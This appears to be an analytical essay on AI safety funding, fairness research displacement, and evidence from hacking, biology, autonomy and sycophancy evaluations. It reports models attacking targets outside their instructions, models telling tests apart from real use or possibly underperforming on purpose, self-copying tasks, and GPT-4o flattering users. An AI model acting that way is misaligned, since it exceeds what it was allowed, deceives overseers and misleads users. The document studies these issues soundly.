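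They found that since 2024, more papers at the two main AI ethics conferences have dealt with malicious uses such as deepfake impersonation, jailbreaking and cyberattacks. This change is smaller but fits the critics' account better. These subjects still get only brief coverage there, and researchers had reasons besides funding to study them, since the tools for such attacks had improved.

### Students and newcomers

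The critics describe recruitment in the most detail but have measured it the least. Ahmed and colleagues open their study of the AI safety community with an imagined student who wants to work on the ethics of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, chooses a career on their advice and ends up building language models at a company. Ahmed and colleagues spend the rest of the study explaining how each step works. Websites and advisers recommend jobs, forums give newcomers colleagues and readers, and prize competitions pay people to try the field's problems.

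That student began with a general interest in ethics and could have become a fairness researcher. But the student is only an example, and Ahmed and colleagues did not count how many people followed that path or what they would have done otherwise. They deliberately left the AI ethics community out of their detailed analysis. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites them for a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking", but they say only that the community's claims are gaining influence. In a talk abstract published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Ahmed attributes this influence to the community's members spreading through companies, universities and policy organisations. That could shape research without any fairness researcher changing fields.

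Open Philanthropy pays for several mentorship programmes for newcomers, including MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. MATS trains more than 100 people a year, and graduates of these programmes have gone into evaluations, loss of control and interpretability. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Transformer's criticism of the field's "tight circle" of donors is more credible because the news site's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

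Transformer also reports a case in which money may have influenced what academics study. The language researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some of their colleagues had taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's computations, partly because of demand for advisers. They explained its appeal with a joke: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If funding and demand for advisers drew academics to interpretability, they could have drawn others to dangerous-capability tests. But Saphra and Wiegreffe's colleagues came from general language research, and nothing suggests that many had been studying bias.

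*How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, a post on the effective altruism movement's own forum, objects that careers organisations "shuttle newcomers" into a few favoured causes, which it lists as pandemic safety, AI safety, animal suffering and global poverty. A student who chooses AI safety from that list may be giving up a career in animal welfare or public health, or one with no connection to effective altruism. The twentyfold rise in applications shows demand for AI safety careers, but without a survey of what applicants had planned to do, it doesn't show a loss to any other field.

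### Attention and the distraction argument

Critics more often say that catastrophe uses up attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was causing harm in the present, a position that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned complaints of this kind into an argument with two premises:

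1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect in the first premise exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

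| Supposed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues | Weakness of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT explains both the boom and the worry | The worry could still have added to the boom |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Academics and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and powerful industries usually play risks down | AI executives signed it too, so they were not playing this risk down |
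| Companies stress future risks | Google withdrew Gemini's image generator in 2024 over biased and inaccurate pictures | A company can react to bad publicity and still lobby mainly about the future |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | President Biden's order covered bias, and California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In March 2025 the drafters of the EU code made assessing discrimination optional and kept loss of control compulsory |

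The comparison with other industries is the least convincing of these replies. Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, but Transformer argues that AI companies benefit from announcing the danger, because they can say that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does and that careful companies should therefore build it first. If this is right, executives could dominate the debate by exaggerating the risk, and the tendency of other industries to play down risks would not count against the premise.

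Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because more attention to one subject need not mean less for another. People who worry about a distant risk may become more interested in regulation generally. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that the social and political damage done by today's AI could make other existential risks worse. If that is right, even someone who cared only about extinction would have a reason to fund work on present harms. However, Open Philanthropy's 2023 call excluded fairness, so this argument evidently did not determine what that money was for.

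Swoboda and colleagues still concede that some distraction is possible. Their example is removing bias and toxic content from training data. Someone focused on present harms might put this first, while someone focused on extinction might consider it useless, so a team with one budget would have to choose. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the group had no obvious reason to want to concede this.

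As evidence that attention to present harms held up, they cite Grunewald, who compared Google searches, policies and funding in 2023. Searches for several AI ethics advocates and organisations stayed level or rose after the risk of extinction from AI became news that spring. In Grunewald's statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation (the typical size of a series' fluctuations) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, and falls of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". For most other subjects the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

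Those estimates would be right only if nothing outside the model affected both kinds of search, but a single news story about AI could easily affect both. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side, called each piece of evidence weak and counted the Bletchley summit as evidence for the critics' view, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

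The strongest evidence on attention comes from experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, preregistered their hypotheses and ran three surveys with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about catastrophic risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real stories in one newspaper's style so that the texts differed in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

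People who read about catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, and every group considered these present harms more likely than catastrophe. The one exception was in the second survey, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third survey, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

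*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that reading a few headlines once does not make people care less about present harms. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but a grantmaker cannot spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result does not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

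Warnings about catastrophe also seem to work poorly on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that worry rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, catastrophe warnings are more likely to have drawn attention away from other subjects among ministers and officials, since a handful of them set a summit's agenda or an institute's remit. No one has tested this effect on them in an experiment.

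AI ethics researchers have two established conferences, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety. Fairness papers are therefore unlikely to have lost publication slots to papers on bioweapons.

### What grants and paper counts can show

The LessWrong history found that money and papers rarely rise together, which seems at first to count against the idea that money steers research. By its count, technical safety spending by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was lower in 2024 on any estimate, while the number of safety papers a year rose from 351 to 2,191.

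But a delay between grant and paper could produce the same pattern. If a grant made in 2021 pays for a doctoral student who publishes in 2024, the number of papers will peak after funding has fallen. The data can't separate this from the opposite possibility, that funders follow researchers, because the history has only one figure per year for each topic, and nearly all the recorded money for evaluation is from two years.

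The measure of mismatch is also sensitive to gaps in the grant list. It divides a topic's actual number of papers by the number expected if its grants produced papers at the field's average rate. Suppose the average were 10 papers per million dollars. A topic with 370 papers and $1 million in grants would then have a ratio of 37, which is the figure for interpretability. If companies and general grants had paid another $9 million for the same work, the ratio would drop to 3.7. Interpretability has depended heavily on company laboratories, especially Anthropic's, so its real funding is probably much higher than the roughly $1 million on record.

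Paper counts can also mislead. These counts come from searching titles and abstracts for set phrases. The single word "interpretability" matched so much ordinary machine-learning research that removing it cut the count severalfold. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because the technique became standard in commercial products, not because safety research grew by that much. Some papers match several topics, so a separate count includes each paper only once. New phrases also take time to catch on, so a subject can appear to start years after researchers began working on it.

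The history also covers only AI safety, so even perfect figures could not show whether fairness research lost anything.

### The displacement inside AI safety

The best-documented case concerns a funder's choice between two kinds of safety research. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, Barnes found that Open Philanthropy's other technical safety grants shrank as it spent heavily on evaluation. This is the right kind of evidence because one organisation made both sets of grants and the fall overlapped with the rise, although part of the fall came before the benchmark call had funded anything.

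The shortage may have been of staff time rather than money, since Open Philanthropy blamed its slow spending partly on trouble hiring senior staff. A small team that spends a year running one large call has less time to look for other projects. If so, a new call can displace existing work even when there is money left in the budget, and a funder can fix the problem by hiring. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical safety research, opened in 2025, suggests that the shortage was temporary.

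The work that lost out was mostly research on controlling and understanding advanced AI. Barnes called such work "direct", as opposed to "investments" such as evaluation and training people, whose benefits come later. Direct work included research on robustness, which is whether a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Robustness is close to reliability, so some of the work that lost out may have been work that critics wanted to protect. Barnes gave no separate figures for robustness. Fairness research could not have lost this money, because Open Philanthropy was not giving it any.

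### What a good test would need

A convincing test would compare applicants who won evaluation grants with those who narrowly missed them. Open Philanthropy knows who applied to its 2023 call and which proposals it nearly funded. Researchers could count the fairness and reliability evaluations that each group published in the few years before and after the decision. If the winners stopped building bias tests and the near-misses carried on, the grants would be the likely reason. Because titles can mislead, someone would have to read the papers to classify them, preferably without knowing who had won.

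Small numbers would make any effect hard to detect. The AI Safety Fund's 2025 round, for example, had only 11 winners. If each would otherwise have written one fairness paper every two years, together they would have written about 16 in three years, and chance alone would often move that total by four in either direction. Their output would have to fall by about half before anyone could tell the effect from luck. Several funders would need to pool their records, which would require sharing confidential applications.

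Comparing applicants would still miss people who never applied. A doctoral student might study hacking instead of bias because the supervisor had just won a grant, and a fairness researcher might leave the field because no funder had invited proposals. To detect shifts in what students study, one could compare thesis topics in departments before and after a large grant with those in similar departments that received none. To learn why fairness researchers left, interviewers would need to find people who published on bias before 2023 and then stopped, and ask what they do now and why they left.

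## Whether the emphasis on catastrophic capabilities was justified

Events since 2023 support the emphasis on hacking tests more than the emphasis on biology tests. AI models struggled with beginners' hacking exercises in 2023 but could take over simulated company networks in 2026. In biology, the largest laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no significant help, although newer models may do better. Critics of the emphasis on catastrophic capabilities also have good evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, without having run any test designed to catch this.

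Whether the emphasis was right is a separate question from whether money caused it. If Open Philanthropy's grants pulled researchers towards hacking tests, the critics would be right about the funder's influence, but the funder might still have chosen well. An emphasis that did not harm fairness research could still be a waste if nobody learned much from the tests. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect it both if the danger was imaginary and if precautions worked. A more useful question is whether the tests measured a real danger early enough for someone to act.

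### The argument and the objections

The argument for the emphasis begins with severity. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would mean 300 expected deaths that year, and a real one could be far worse.

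The objection is that these probabilities are guesses. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, which corresponds to between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths. An estimate that varies 200-fold can support almost any ranking of priorities. The estimate also includes outbreaks that don't involve AI, and a test prevents deaths only if it leads somebody to stop an attack.

Defenders add that few tests for catastrophic capabilities existed in 2023, so an extra one was likely to teach people more than an extra bias test. The published benchmarks fit this description, but bias tests were plentiful only for chatbots that answer single questions. Tests of whether an agent treats people fairly were also scarce, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 call excluded them. The scarcity argument was weaker by 2025, when the funder narrowed its second call to catastrophic risks, because governments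 and the leading companies were already running catastrophic-capability tests themselves.

The need for warning is a stronger reason for the emphasis. A developer can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. Tests therefore have to come before the harm, and they help only if someone acts on their warnings. But early evidence is weak, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed.

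Finally, defenders say that reliability needs less philanthropic funding because customers already pay for it. A company whose agent books the wrong flights will lose business. But this argument does not cover fairness. When an employer buys a hiring tool, any discrimination harms the applicants, who are not the customers. In this respect a biased hiring tool resembles a model that helps someone make a weapon, because both can harm people outside the sale. Anyone who thinks philanthropy should pay for tests that the market neglects has a reason to fund tests for both.

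Even if every step holds, the argument justifies spending a large share of the budget on catastrophic risks, but not all of it. A tenth of the $25 million from the 2023 call would have paid for several fairness benchmarks for agents and left $22.5 million for everything else. The best reply is that a small staff can judge only a few subjects well. That is a reason to specialise, but it does not imply that fairness mattered less.

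### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models for hacking ability since 2023. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in the early tests rarely completed tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience.

| Date | What the best models did in the UK institute's tests |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks |
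| 2025 | Completed 50 percent of apprentice-level tasks and, for the first time, some expert-level ones |
| April 2026 | Completed 73 percent of expert-level tasks; took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Later in 2026 | Took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one in 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Took over a better-defended network in every completed attempt |

The April result came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that a capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many computers. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16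 for the next best model.

The harder network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

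These results have limits, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders would be a harder target, although many organisations don't have any. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

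Sceptics argued in the spring that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the public evidence by combining about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. On that skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

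Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in Mythos Preview's ability to discover software flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Anthropic had given the model to selected companies to secure their software. But Anthropic had offered them up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which had already been heavily checked, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than older tools.

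The sceptics were right about part of the claim, but hacking ability did rise very quickly, and the tests detected this before the strongest models were widely available. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start. That advantage is short-lived. UK AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

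This evidence justifies the emphasis on catastrophic capabilities better than it justifies particular grants. The improvement in Epoch AI's index came largely from two newer benchmarks, the UK institute's simulated networks and Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on Cybench about 20 months after the benchmark's release. Cybench was useful in its time, but a funder who wants continuing warnings has to keep paying for new benchmarks.

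### Biology

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists at written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But making a virus also requires keeping cells alive and handling tiny quantities of liquid, skills that no written test measures.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on this question so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading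 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent of the other group, and got further through most procedures even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

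The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virologists, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other trials suggest that AI helps people more with reasoning than with hands-on work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the table shows some of them.

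| Published | Participants | Task | Effect of AI, compared with not having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, RAND | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack on paper | No significant gain |
| 2024, Anthropic | 30 experts | Mixed tasks on weapons | No significant gain |
| 2025, Anthropic | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of a gain |
| 2026, Active Site | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished, against 6.6 percent |
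| 2026, Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the tools. The study is limited because participants knew which group they were in and only ten people from outside science did most of the written tests. But the UK institute reported a similar result, finding that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus from genetic material.

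*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, fits these findings. It concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions. None of the controlled trials in the table tests that group in a laboratory, so the emphasis on novices may have left out more dangerous people.

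The newest evidence makes the trial's result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a step in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA to join together, which takes analysis but no manual skill. The original count was that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. Bad advice from the AI had often caused the errors. Of those 29, 12 went on to succeed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. SecureBio sells and studies such tests, which gives it an interest in the danger being real, but the recount is based on what participants wrote down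 at the time.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which gives grants for biosecurity. People worried about catastrophe therefore helped fund a study whose result made the danger look smaller. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish. After learning that 5.2 percent had finished, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

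This supports the defenders' view that evaluation can correct beliefs, but the funding came in an odd order. Open Philanthropy had given $2.9 million for the written questions of LAB-Bench before the trial, which cost $1.9 million. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), thinks the trial should have happened sooner and blames the delay more on a shortage of people able to run one than on a shortage of money. Meanwhile, companies had started adding safeguards to new models because their own tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. That was a reasonable precaution, but the trial suggests that mid-2025 models were less dangerous than those tests implied.

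### Autonomy

Tests of autonomy measure abilities that would help an AI system escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer. In the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded at less than 5 percent of a set of simplified self-copying tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60 percent. They did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to copy themselves and keep running. The institute had not seen any model try to copy itself without being asked.

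By September 2026, concern had shifted from models' capabilities to their unauthorized actions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked targets outside its instructions more often than its predecessors did. It also noted that other AI systems had recently attacked real targets during hacking tests.

The scarcity argument works best for this subject, since hardly anyone else was asking for such tests in 2023. The evidence so far shows that models are becoming more capable and sometimes disobey, but they are still a long way from being systems that humans cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test proves less than it did in 2023.

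### Flattery and companion chatbots

The critics' best example is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account of the episode, published in early May, OpenAI said it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This seems to have weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The model did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its routine checks for the most capable models covered bioweapons and cyberattacks.

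The episode counts against the argument that the market takes care of reliability. Users rewarded the fault, at least at first, so a company that followed its customers' ratings made the product worse. The episode is weaker evidence that catastrophic-capability testing crowded out other work. OpenAI had researchers studying sycophancy but had not made their work part of its release process. Concern about advanced AI had also helped produce the kind of test that OpenAI lacked. Anthropic's researchers had already published tests for sycophancy alongside their questions on the dangers of advanced AI, because a model that tells people what they want to hear is also hard to supervise.

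The cases against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, are more serious. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked intensely for months with one of its chatbots. Families in other states also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida case go ahead, and that autumn the company said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

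Catching this would have required studies of long conversations with vulnerable users, which were rare in 2023 and 2024. A hacking benchmark or a test of racial bias would not have caught it. The critics are right that testing neglected harm to ordinary people, but the missing work was not mainly the fairness research they usually defend. The emphasis on catastrophe also does not easily explain Character.AI's own failure, since the company did not help found the Frontier Model Forum and was not one of the 16 that made commitments at Seoul.

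Developers have since added such tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main new model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. That October it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new releases. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. A small fault could therefore reach many people, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse.

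Government testers have moved in the same direction. UK AISI found that more than a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or companionship, and it runs randomised trials of emotional dependence. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy. In each case the work grew after the harm became public. Expanding the work after the harm is tolerable when a company can undo a mistake in three days, but not when someone has died.

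### What testing cannot show

Some of the sharpest criticism of catastrophic-capability testing comes from people who fear catastrophe, including Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a system, it can do at least that much, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it.

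Their example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try again. The paper also concludes that testers cannot reliably forecast what the next model will do, because a dangerous ability may arrive at the same time as the milder one meant to give warning. Nor can they establish whether an autonomous system is safe, because it might use abilities its testers never found, or deliberately do badly in the test.

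The record since 2024 supports much of this. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two leading models also beat that trend. The institute's short tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models properly. A later version of Mythos Preview also doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones, although Anthropic had not released a new model.

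Written biology tests, by contrast, made mid-2025 models look more dangerous than they were in the hands of novices. Barnett and Thiergart give this kind of error less attention. They warn that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another, but they worry mainly that tests make models look too weak. A funder who pays only for more written questions can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

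Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing should continue, but that nobody should rely on it as the main way of keeping AI safe. This weakens the case for funding tests to certify that a model is safe. More tests cannot do that, and the money might do more good in security or in research on controlling AI, which was Barnes's complaint about Open Philanthropy in 2024. There is still a case for funding tests to raise an alarm, since they only have to show what a model can do, as the hacking results of 2026 did. Realistic trials with people, better methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and access for outside testers look like better uses of funding than another fixed set of questions, which mostly does not address the weaknesses that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

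Bias tests have the same limit, since a model that passes BBQ may still rank job applicants unfairly. But fairness researchers can also audit the decisions a hiring system has made, whereas researchers cannot wait for similar evidence about engineered pandemics. This is the best reason for spending heavily on tests of catastrophic capabilities before release. It also suggests that fairness funding would do the most good if spent on audits of systems already in use.
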